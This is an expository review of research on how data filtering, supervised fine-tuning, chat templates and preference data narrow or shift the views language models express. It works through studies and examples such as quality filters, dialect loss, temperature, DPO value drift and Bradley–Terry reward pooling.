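In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026), a model rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar classifiers rose more. Rewriting moved roughly 5% to 7% of pages from rejection to acceptance, depending on the classifier. Three students graded each of 100 pages by the Llama model's criteria, and their scores averaged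 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked these pages because rewriting made the most difference to them, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

Quality classifiers have had uneven results in languages other than English. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), extending a classifier's training data improved models' results by almost half a percentage point in Spanish, but the Arabic version did worse than no filtering. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), from an Arabic project, reports that two of its three classifiers identified none of the high-quality pages in one test. These studies measure whether a filter improves a model or recognises good pages, but not whose writing it removes. Most evidence about which authors are filtered out still concerns English.

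Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, but real pipelines apply several in a row. If three independent filters each kept 90% of average pages but only 75% of one group's pages, 73% of the average pages would survive all three, compared with 42% of the group's. Filters that reject the same pages would do less harm in combination.

### Harmful text and the people it mentions

Many developers also remove text that a word list or classifier marks as toxic. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on English web text that named identifiable people. A common list of sexual words removed 4.2% of sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. They conclude that filtering affects women most, which is true of the word lists and toxicity classifiers. But the two quality filters removed far more text, and they removed mentions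 of men at a higher rate. One of them, based on pages linked from Reddit, removed 44.6% of sentences naming Western men and 33.1% of those naming Western women. If mentions fell in proportion to the sentences removed, that filter alone would raise women's share of the people named from about 21% to 25%.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, reports that among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, the list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Because the calculation excluded unflagged sentences, these percentages don't measure how often filtering removes such sentences from web text overall. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, including a description of how doctors examine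 warts. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the students would probably agree with the filters more often on a random sample.

### African American Language

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 training corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar (for example, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly). A classifier found it in at most 0.18% of documents. The share was about 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which consists of the FineWeb pages with high educational scores. Selecting for educational value thus seems to have cut the share about thirtyfold.

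The researchers also ran 16 filters on equal numbers of web documents that the classifier had labelled as African American Language and as White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American Language documents. However, the labels are poor. Native speakers checked documents from another corpus that the classifier had labelled as African American Language with at least 80% confidence, the same threshold used in the filter comparison, and recognised the dialect in less than a third of them. Many were lists of search terms and artists' names, which there is good reason to filter out. Some of the difference in removal rates may therefore have nothing to do with dialect.

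More text would not necessarily improve representation either. In C4, which had already been filtered with a block list, native speakers of African American Language judged that 51% of the texts with features of the language were probably not written by a native speaker. Some were written by companies imitating the language on social media.

### What filtering does to a model

These audits counted pages but did not train models to test the effect of the missing ones. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) did train models, though they match images to captions and do not write text. It compared three kinds of training data: only images with English captions, images with captions in any language, and the same worldwide images with all captions machine-translated into English. Three models were trained on each kind of data, and each model processed 10 billion image-caption pairs.

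The translated data separate the effect of worldwide images from the effect of many languages. Models trained on them identified 49.5% of landmarks, compared with 43.8% for English-only models, one of which mistook Tehran's Milad Tower for the CN Tower in Toronto. On photographs of household objects, the accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes was 27.4 points with the translated data and 32.5 with English only. But the English-only models did better on the field's two standard benchmarks, which consist mostly of Western images, by 2.1 points on ImageNet and about 5 on COCO. A developer who chose filters by those benchmarks would choose the English-only filter, which discards images captioned in other languages.

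The same could happen with text, since the Olmo team also used benchmark scores to choose its mixture of topics. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about language models, and it measured recognition of objects and places, not moral or political views.

### The case for filtering

The raw web is not a fair sample of human opinion. Much of it is spam, pornography, menus and legal notices, and crawls now also include pages written by language models. *Fanar* (2025), which describes an Arabic system, reports that pages with low educational scores included adverts and adult content that earlier filters had missed. The TildeOpen team found poor machine translations among the most common sources in its languages. Without filters, a model might learn less about Mongolia, because the few useful pages would be a smaller part of the total.

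Filtering can also improve performance outside English. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), a Llama 2 model further trained on filtered Romanian text consistently outperformed one further trained on unfiltered text. But the comparison used benchmark scores, which do not measure whether the model lost any perspectives. A developer can accept the need for filtering and still object to a particular filter. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) proposes removing bad lines instead of whole documents, which might drop the menus from the Mongolian blog but keep the story.

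### Does prediction itself favour the majority?

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that homogenisation would occur even with a perfectly representative corpus, because next-token prediction inherently favours likely continuations and smooths over outliers. They cite no experiment for this, and the mathematics of the objective supports Sorensen and colleagues' view that next-token prediction encourages a model to match its corpus.

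Training minimises cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that after the question "Should I move in with my ageing parents?", 80% of the texts in the corpus continue with "Yes" and 20% with "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of q, its average loss is:

L(q) = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

The loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.500 at q = 0.8, 0.545 at q = 0.9 and 0.929 at q = 0.99. At q = 1 it is infinite, because the model assigns zero probability to something that happens a fifth of the time. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), so the minimum is at q = 0.8 and the objective penalises a model for exaggerating the majority.

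Sourati and colleagues' description is much more accurate for the text that users see, because of how software picks tokens from the model's probabilities. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the 80/20 split unchanged. At 0.6, the setting that Karouzos and colleagues used for the Olmo models, the odds of 4 to 1 become 4^(1/0.6), or about 10 to 1, so the split is about 91/9. As the temperature approaches 0, the software always picks the most likely token and the split becomes 100/0. Rare views lose the largest share of their probability. At 0.6, an answer with a probability of 1% against a single alternative would appear about once in 2,100 replies. Lowering the temperature doesn't change the model, so anyone who can raise it back to 1 gets the original split.

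However, low temperature does not always help the majority view, because it favours the most probable token, which may not express the most common opinion. Suppose the 80% who favour moving in begin their answers with eight different words, each with a probability of 10%, while the other 20% all begin with "No". At a temperature of 0.6, the probability of "No" rises from 20% to about 28%, and at 0 every answer begins with "No".

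The mathematical argument also depends on the model learning every pattern in its corpus. Real models have limited capacity and training time, and a custom that appears on a few dozen pages contributes almost nothing to the average loss, so a model may fail to learn how answers differ between places. Suppose that nine-tenths of the relevant pages are American and 20% of them recommend moving in, while one-tenth are Indian and 90% of them do. A model that could not distinguish the two contexts would recommend moving in 27% of the time in both, which is the overall average. The American answers would shift by 7 percentage points and the Indian ones by 63. The model would still reproduce the corpus-wide split, but the Indian answers would lose most of what distinguished them.

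The order of the training data also matters. Pouget and colleagues trained image models on five parts worldwide data to one part English-only data and varied only the order. Landmark accuracy was 49.7% when they mixed the two throughout, 49.8% when the worldwide data came last and 45.9% when the English-only data came last. Ending with English-only data removed most of the advantage over a model trained on nothing else. A corpus that is balanced overall can therefore still produce a narrow base model if the narrowest text comes last. The effect may be weaker for Olmo 3, whose midtraining on selected text is less than 2% of its pretraining tokens, compared with the one-sixth share of English-only data in this experiment.

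## Supervised fine-tuning: how example answers set a model's default views

A base model can continue the question about ageing parents in many ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives it a settled way of answering. SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining but on far fewer texts, and it applies the loss only to the answer in each text because the prompt is given as context.

### One answer per prompt

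Let x be a prompt and y an example answer of n tokens. The loss for that example is:

L = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability the model gives to the next token in the example. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) describes the target as "one-hot", meaning that the example's token counts as entirely right and every other token as entirely wrong.

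Pretraining and SFT both use one-hot targets, but in pretraining the same question appears on many pages with different answers, so a model that exaggerates the majority answer has a higher loss on the pages that give other answers. An SFT dataset usually contains a question only once, with one answer.

Suppose that each recommendation is a single token, and that the base model gives 40% to living nearby, 35% to moving in and 25% to paid care. The only training example recommends living nearby. If p is the probability of that answer, the loss is −ln p, which is 0.92 at 40%, 0.11 at 90% and 0 at 100%. The model gives each option a raw score, then turns the scores into probabilities. A training step raises the score of the example's answer in proportion to 1 − p and lowers each other score in proportion to its own probability. A step of size 1 on these scores would add 0.6 for living nearby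 and subtract 0.35 and 0.25 from the other two, which changes the split from 40/35/25 to about 62/21/17. Moving in became less likely only because the example recommended something else, not because anyone judged it to be bad advice. Each further pass through the data moves the scores in the same direction again.

In a real model, learning from one prompt also affects answers to similar prompts, so other examples that recommend moving in would make that advice more probable again. Over a large dataset, the loss again favours matching the proportions in the data, which are now those of the example answers. SFT can therefore narrow a model if there are too few examples to show the range of reasonable answers, or if the examples, even if there are many, come from a source that nearly always takes the same view. More examples of the same kind would help only with the first problem.

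Klypa and Cherednichenko measured the overall effect of fine-tuning on variety in six models. They trained the models on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers, and compared replies before and after using Self-BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much replies to the same prompt share words and phrases. Repetition rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. For OLMo-2-13B, it rose from 13.9 to 45.0 on simple requests and from 12.3 to 24.5 on short stories. A language model acting as judge also rated the replies as better after fine-tuning, so some of the lost variety was probably poor text. The exception was Qwen3-8B on stories. It had already been through post-training, and it kept trying to reason step by step instead of continuing the story.

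They attribute the drop in variety to the model neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting what it learned in pretraining. Their evidence is that two alternative loss functions preserved more variety than the standard one. One gives more weight to answers to which the model assigns low probability, and the other is meant to limit forgetting. But both also keep a model from becoming very confident, which would raise variety whatever caused the drop, so the result supports their explanation less than it seems to. Self-BLEU also compares only wording, and a model can lose many phrasings while still expressing the same views.

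### Teachers and the views they pass on

A few models wrote much of the commonly used SFT data. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote Alpaca's answers and most of its instructions, starting from 175 human-written examples. WildChat, another popular dataset, consists of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, mostly answered by GPT-3.5. A model fine-tuned on such data is trained to copy another model's answers, including any habits that model picked up in its own post-training.

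In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' views during supervised fine-tuning. They selected 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion and immigration, from PRISM, a collection of prompts about values from people in 75 countries. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They fine-tuned four base models, Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion), on either WildChat or Alpaca, and saved copies of each model during training.

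Each saved copy answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over the topic's questions. Two of them checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000 cases.

Fine-tuning on WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's share of neutral answers about immigration by 0.38. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca raised that share by only 0.01 and the share of supportive answers by 0.15. These differences match the training data, since among examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The developers of both datasets wanted models that follow instructions and did not set out to teach a position on immigration.

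The shift came early. With WildChat, the neutral share came close to its eventual peak after 9% of the training steps, about a quarter of the way through the first of three passes over the data. The model had not yet seen any example twice, so memorising individual answers can't explain the shift. The model seems to have learned a general manner of answering contested questions and applied it to questions that were not in the data.

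The two datasets differ in more than the teacher model. WildChat has more than five times as many training examples as Alpaca, and its prompts come from real users, who bring up politics in ways that a model inventing tasks may not. Having several teachers answer the same prompts would better isolate the teacher's effect. The measure is also a poor guide to plurality, because a neutral answer may either present the cases for open and closed borders fairly, as Overton pluralism requires, or decline to discuss them. Bhatia and colleagues trace WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5's tendency towards "refusal-style, neutral responses", which suggests that much of it came from declining to discuss the issue.

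### How far preference data move the views afterwards

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They tried three methods: PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF; DPO; and SimPO, a relative of DPO that does not refer back to the starting model and largely stops pushing once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. They conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift". With UltraFeedback, the neutral share and then the supportive share changed as follows:

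| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.05 / +0.05 | −0.10 / +0.11 | −0.18 / +0.20 |
| DPO | −0.13 / +0.07 | −0.12 / +0.02 | −0.10 / +0.01 |
| SimPO | −0.10 / +0.11 | −0.17 / +0.18 | −0.24 / +0.27 |

"Minimal" describes the abortion results fairly, but SimPO's shift of 0.27 on climate change is larger than the 0.15 by which Alpaca raised support for immigration. The share of neutral answers fell in all nine cases. DPO also raised opposition by 0.06 to 0.10, while the other two methods changed it by at most 0.03. Standard preference data moved these models less than WildChat had, and mostly away from neutrality.

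The researchers suggest that the shifts are small because the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same side. The answers differ instead in length, tone and style, so training on them does little to change a model's position. To test this, the researchers had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then made two versions of the data, one with the supportive answer always marked as preferred and the other with the opposing answer.

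DPO raised Llama-3-3B's support for immigration by 0.53 when the preference data favoured supportive answers. When the data favoured opposing answers, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, which did not become its main stance. It was thus easier for DPO to amplify a view that SFT had already made likely than to instil an unlikely one. SimPO raised support by 0.15. PPO left support unchanged when the data favoured it and lowered it by 0.02 when the data favoured opposition. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty, and weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts.

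Only DPO clearly responded to the wider gap between paired answers. PPO and SimPO moved support for immigration slightly more with ordinary UltraFeedback data than with pairs built to disagree, although the two sets of runs may have started from different fine-tuned models. The experiment shows that preference data with opposed values can greatly change a model's stance under DPO, a common method, but it doesn't establish that the similarity of ordinary pairs is the only reason the other methods have smaller effects.

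### What the base model already leaned towards

*Value Drifts* finds that SFT sets a model's values, but it does not examine pretraining, so it does not show how much the base model contributed. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied both pretraining and post-training for Olmo 3 in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. They used language models to classify samples of the training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither. They also tested the model after each stage on 239 statements from European voting-advice websites.

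Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in the pretraining data and by 6.28 to 1 in the SFT data, although only 2.6% of the SFT documents leaned either way. On eight policy issues, such as welfare and migration, the base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions, but more weakly. On five of the eight, the stance in the SFT data was significantly stronger than in the pretraining data. On this evidence, SFT strengthened views already present in the base model and made the model's answers more consistent with them.

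These are correlations across eight issues in one family of models. Base models are also bad at answering questionnaires, so a base model's weak lean may partly reflect muddled answers. Training on WildChat instead pushed Llama towards taking no side. Both results are compatible with pretraining often supplying a model's view and SFT controlling how strongly the model commits to it.

A model's defaults can also differ sharply from the shares in its SFT data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four current models for 20,000 stories with prompts such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "Mara", "keeper" and "lighthouse". For Olmo 3, one of the four models, only 3.0% of the stories in the SFT data contained any of these words. The share was 8.0% in its preference data and 10.9% in its reinforcement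 learning data, still far below the share in the generated stories.

Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, leaving the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice. The wording of the requests could also matter. Much of the fiction in the SFT data is fan fiction, presumably written for users who named the characters they wanted. When a user only says "write a story", the model may draw on the much smaller set of stories that answered similarly vague requests. If something similar happens with advice, a view that is rare in the SFT data overall could still become the default for users who give no details.

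### Chat templates as a cue

Chat software wraps each message in a template, a fixed set of markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. SFT examples normally carry the same markers, so a model may learn to associate the markers with the assistant's way of answering.

*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five instruction-tuned models on nine tasks, including story completion, everyday questions and requests for news. Each model received the same requests inside its full chat template and as plain text. The templated replies were less varied in 41 of 45 comparisons. When Mistral-7B completed five-sentence stories, the average embedding distance between replies was 0.21 with the template and 0.47 without it. In another test, a model wrote 1,024 random news headlines in each format. The plain prompt produced headlines about sport, health and politics,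 while nearly all the templated headlines were about science.

Raising the temperature added less variety when the template was present. Replacing the real markers with meaningless ones of the same shape, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", recovered only a little variety. This suggests that the model responds to the layout of a dialogue and not just to the particular symbols.

When Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on templated examples and then tested it with plain prompts, without the template, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 39% to 24%, and it followed instructions about half as well. A second copy, fine-tuned on the same examples without any template markers, scored 44% on the mathematics and gave replies about as varied as the first copy's under plain prompts. The mismatch between training and use caused the drop in accuracy, not the absence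 of markers itself.

Some of the extra variety under plain prompts is probably worthless, because a model that doesn't recognise a request may produce another kind of text, and the diversity scores did not exclude such replies. The tasks also were not about values. Still, changing the prompt format did not change the model's weights, so any useful variety that returned had survived fine-tuning and its earlier absence was a case of default collapse rather than missing knowledge. The format may also explain part of the difference between a base model, which usually gets plain text, and an assistant prompted in its template.

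### Fine-tuning on survey answers

If the problem is the teachers' narrow range, an obvious remedy is to fine-tune on answers from people in many countries. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Bolivia, China and the United States. They trained on 20 respondents per country, using 31 questions in three wordings each, and tested on 80 respondents per country. Each prompt gave a respondent's country, region, age, sex, education, class and marital status, and the model had to answer as that person.

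After fine-tuning, every model's answers matched those of the real respondents more closely, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. The score gives full credit for the same answer and, where the options form a scale, partial credit for a nearby one. The diversity measure reverses this score and applies it to pairs of personas from different countries, so a higher number means their answers differ more. Diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning to below 11 in every model afterwards. The real respondents scored 37.9. Gemma-2 scored lowest, at 0.5, after training on data that excluded the United States and Australia, so its answers barely differed from one country to another.

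Part of this trade-off follows from the scoring. If a group's opinions split 40/35/25, a model that always gives the most common answer matches 40% of respondents. A model that samples answers in the group's own proportions reproduces the group faithfully but matches only 34.5% on average (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345), which is 5.5 percentage points lower.

Zhang and colleagues also tested models at temperature 0, so a model that had learned the 40/35/25 split perfectly would still choose the 40% option every time. If that option were the most common answer in every country, the model's measured diversity would be zero even though its probabilities were exactly right. The human figure of 37.9 comes from individuals, many of whom disagree with their own group's majority. A fairer comparison would use the differences between groups' most common answers, which would give a lower human figure.

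This can't be the whole explanation, because the untuned models also answered at temperature 0 and their top answers varied more. Fine-tuning may have taught the models, correctly, that age and marital status are weak predictors of someone's opinions, but it also taught them some things that were wrong. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat", while nearly every fine-tuned model chose "not very much" for every persona. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models favored this middling answer because it is close to the others. But partial credit falls in equal steps with distance, and under such a rule an option that more than half of people choose always scores best, so "somewhat" would have scored higher. The models may have missed it because the researchers deliberately picked training respondents with varied answers, so the most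 common answer in training may not have been the most common in the population.

The effects on minorities were uneven. Zhang and colleagues report lower fit for the worst-served group of Nigerians, with Qwen2.5 falling from 51.5 to 37.6. But when the training data covered all 14 countries, fit for that group fell in three models and rose in three. Leaving out two rich English-speaking countries, the United States and Australia, did not protect the group, whose fit then fell in all six models.

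### Low rank, or too little data?

Zhang and colleagues propose that a deeper cause is the tendency of neural network training to favour "low-rank" solutions, in which a model's internal representations vary along only a few independent directions. They argue that pretraining already uses most of the available space, so fine-tuning is confined to the little that remains and discards the less prominent cultural distinctions. To look for evidence of this, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in a model's original set remained after fine-tuning, and fewer neurons joined the set than left it.

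They present this as an interpretation, not as proof of a cause, and the evidence supports no more than that. A list of the most active neurons doesn't measure rank. A model that gives everyone the same answer would probably use fewer neurons whatever made its answers uniform, so the shrinking set of active neurons could be a result of the loss of diversity rather than its cause.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, provide stronger evidence that a narrow space for updates is not enough to cause flattening. They also fine-tuned small models on survey answers, using low-rank adaptation, which by design restricts changes to the model to a few directions. Their models did not flatten.

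Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two answers to the same question from the same demographic group would agree. If a group splits 40/35/25 across three options, two people agree 34.5% of the time. For the models, they calculated agreement from the probabilities given to all the options, not just the top answer. Before fine-tuning, two answers from the same model agreed 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers in three of the four models. After about 3,000 training examples, the typical ratio of model agreement to human agreement was within 10% of 1 for all four models on all three surveys, including the World Values Survey.

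Fine-tuning on a small dataset could increase the error at first. Qwen3.5-2B started close to the human level, but its ratio rose to 2.22 early in fine-tuning on an American survey before falling. Skobelev and colleagues show mathematically why the error has to shrink eventually. The gap between the model's rate of agreement and the group's can't exceed the square root of the model's excess loss, which is its average loss minus the lowest any model could achieve. With an excess loss of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.10, so two answers from a model of the 40/35/25 group would match between 24.5% and 44.5% of the time.

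Zhang and colleagues used over 24,000 training examples, well above the number at which the other models recovered. The most likely reason for the opposite result is that they recorded only top answers, while the other team read whole distributions. Zhang and colleagues also compared personas across countries, while the other team compared answers within a group. A model could reproduce the disagreements among Nigerians fairly well and still make Nigerians and Serbians too similar. Reading the answer probabilities of Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned models would help explain why the results differ.

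*Aligned but Flattened* has other limitations. All the prompts were in English, although the survey respondents answered in their own languages. Twenty respondents are very few to represent a country, especially its minorities. No model had more than 9 billion parameters, and larger models may keep more of the differences between personas.

Skobelev and colleagues' result depends on having thousands of answers from the people the model should resemble. Their mathematics applies to any source of examples. An ordinary instruction dataset has far more than 3,000 examples, but if one assistant wrote them all, a student model that learns them well will approach that assistant's range of views.

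## Preference data: who judges the answers and what they tend to favour

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model one answer to copy. Preference data record judges' choices between several answers to the same prompt. They could therefore record disagreements about values, but most preference datasets contain very few.

### One comparison from prompt to label

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes PRISM, a preference dataset in which 1,500 participants write their own prompts and rate the answers. The instructions ask each participant for two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answer the participant's first prompt in no more than 50 words each. The participant rates each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without being told what a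 good answer is, and the model rated highest continues the conversation.

Other datasets differ at each of these steps. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, judges chose the more helpful and honest of two answers for half of the labels and the less harmful one for the other half. UltraFeedback used GPT-4 as the judge, and Olmo 3 Think's pairs had no judge. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of these pipelines, classifies them by who judges, how detailed the judgements are and how many qualities they cover.

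Developers seldom have to resolve disagreements, because most prompts have only one judge. If that judge believes that children owe their parents a home, the label shows that the answer about moving in won, but not that the next judge would have rejected it. When several people do judge the same item, researchers commonly keep only the majority vote. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared two existing datasets with their own, Community Alignment:

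| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Judges | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Share not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Judges per prompt | 1 | 1 | 10 or more for 2,582 prompts |
| Separates the judges' answers | No | Yes | Yes |

HH-RLHF's judges each made almost 1,500 comparisons on average. The dataset doesn't separate the comparisons by judge, so nobody can check whether the judges disagreed along cultural lines.

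### Who judges

PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, but all spoke English, and they were disproportionately White, Western and educated. Even so, Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the 21 models depended on whom they asked. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. No model was Americans' first choice more than 45% of the time when compared with three randomly chosen others.

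The researchers also simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. Panels of 100 American men chose models that suited Americans as a whole less well than those chosen by representative panels. Panels of 100 white Americans chose models that suited Americans as a whole better than those chosen by representative panels, but suited non-white Americans worse. Developers who look only at average satisfaction would therefore miss that the model serves non-white Americans less well.

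These results show that the choice of judges affects which model wins, but they don't show that values are the reason. Participants also gave lower ratings to refusals and higher ratings to longer answers. Such features explained only 6% of the variation in ratings, so the rest could reflect values, other aspects of style or chance. The models date from 2023.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested values more directly. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose among four answers. Two answers leaned towards opposite ends of a value scale, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's default. The main analysis used two scales from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One runs from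 traditional and religious values to secular-rational values, and the other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

In all five countries, people's average choices centred near the balanced answer, with many people on either side, so judges from a single country can disagree widely about values. The study probably overstates the spread, because each person's score on a scale rests on only about seven choices, and chance alone would make people's scores differ.

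*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found almost no sign that judges in the English part of Community Alignment favour answers that agree with them. The chosen answer was more agreeable than a rejected one in 16.5% of comparisons, less agreeable in 15.7%, and equally agreeable in the rest.

### Answers too alike to choose between

Even a broad panel of judges can choose only among the answers it sees. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues gave 21 models the same prompts in English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people had scores at or above the lowest model's on both scales. The models leaned less strongly towards these values in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

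Preference datasets usually get their candidate answers by sampling independently from one or more models. When the researchers drew sets of four answers from a model this way, an average of only 15% of sets included at least one traditional answer, and 30% included at least one survival answer. Many datasets offer only two answers, and at that rate between 8% and 15% of pairs would include a traditional answer. In the other pairs, a judge with traditional values has no traditional answer to choose and may decide by length or tone instead.

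To see how much this matters, the researchers built three datasets from PRISM's prompts. In the first, the candidate answers came from one Llama model sampled repeatedly. In the second, they came from PRISM's original 21 models, and in the third, from one Llama model asked to write four responses "that represent diverse values". GPT-4o judged the answers in all three datasets, each time favouring one end of one value scale. The researchers then trained two Llama models on the results, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning.

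Models trained on either set of ordinary candidates, even the set from 21 different models, expressed the favoured value more strongly than the original models only about half the time, which is close to chance. Models trained on the deliberately varied candidates did so about 70% to 90% of the time. The judge applied a single value, so neither a narrow panel nor disagreement among judges can explain the failure with ordinary candidates. GPT-4o also scored the trained models, which may have inflated the scores of the successful ones, but it scored the models from all three datasets. The result fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that the chosen and rejected answers in standard datasets usually take the same side.

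### One score for two groups

Suppose that the judges are varied and the answers differ. Developers still have to turn the choices into scores. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a judge prefers answer a is:

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

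The predicted probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. A difference of 0 gives each answer a 50% chance, and a difference of 2.2 gives the higher-scoring answer a 90% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose 60% of the judges come from families where adult children move in with their parents, and 40% from families where they live apart. Each judge picks their own family's custom 90% of the time. A reward model trained on the larger group alone would score moving in 2.2 points higher than living apart, and one trained on the smaller group alone would score it 2.2 points lower. In the pooled data, moving in wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of comparisons, which gives it a lead of 0.32, a mild preference that neither group holds. The pooled data would look the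 same if every judge were nearly indifferent. Preference optimisation can then make the model favour moving in almost every time, even though the lead is small.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward must misrepresent a group in proportion to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the judgements and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. With two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences, which in the example is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The smaller group supplies 40% of the judgements, so its error is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, the distance between the pooled 58% and the 10% of the time that this group chooses moving in. The larger group's error is 0.32. Since η is a share of judgements and not of the population, a large community becomes a minority in the data if developers recruit few judges from it.

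Chakraborty and colleagues overstate their main theorem by calling it an impossibility result. It compares a single reward with a separate reward for each group, and one average obviously can't equal several different numbers. Their experiment is more informative. It used film reviews and two artificial groups of judges, a majority that wanted positive text and a minority that wanted short text. The trained model wrote very positive text and ignored length, so the minority didn't get what it wanted, even though a review can easily be both short and positive.

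However, the answer most judges prefer does not always get the highest reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the judge's income or religion. It proves that with unlimited data and every pair of answers compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

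Suppose that the models also suggest arranging care from abroad, and that judges now choose consistently. The 60% rank moving in first, living nearby second and care from abroad last. The 40% rank living nearby first, care from abroad second and moving in last. Moving in beats each of the other answers 60% of the time. Living nearby beats moving in 40% of the time and care from abroad 100% of the time, for an average of 70%, so it gets the highest score. The fitted reward model would predict that 58% of judges prefer living nearby to moving in, although 60% prefer moving in. Without care from abroad, which nobody ranks first, moving in would have won. The choice of candidate answers can change which view wins even when the candidates include every view.

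The 60% could get their way by falsely ranking the option of living nearby last. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a Borda count can give judges an incentive to misreport their preferences like this.

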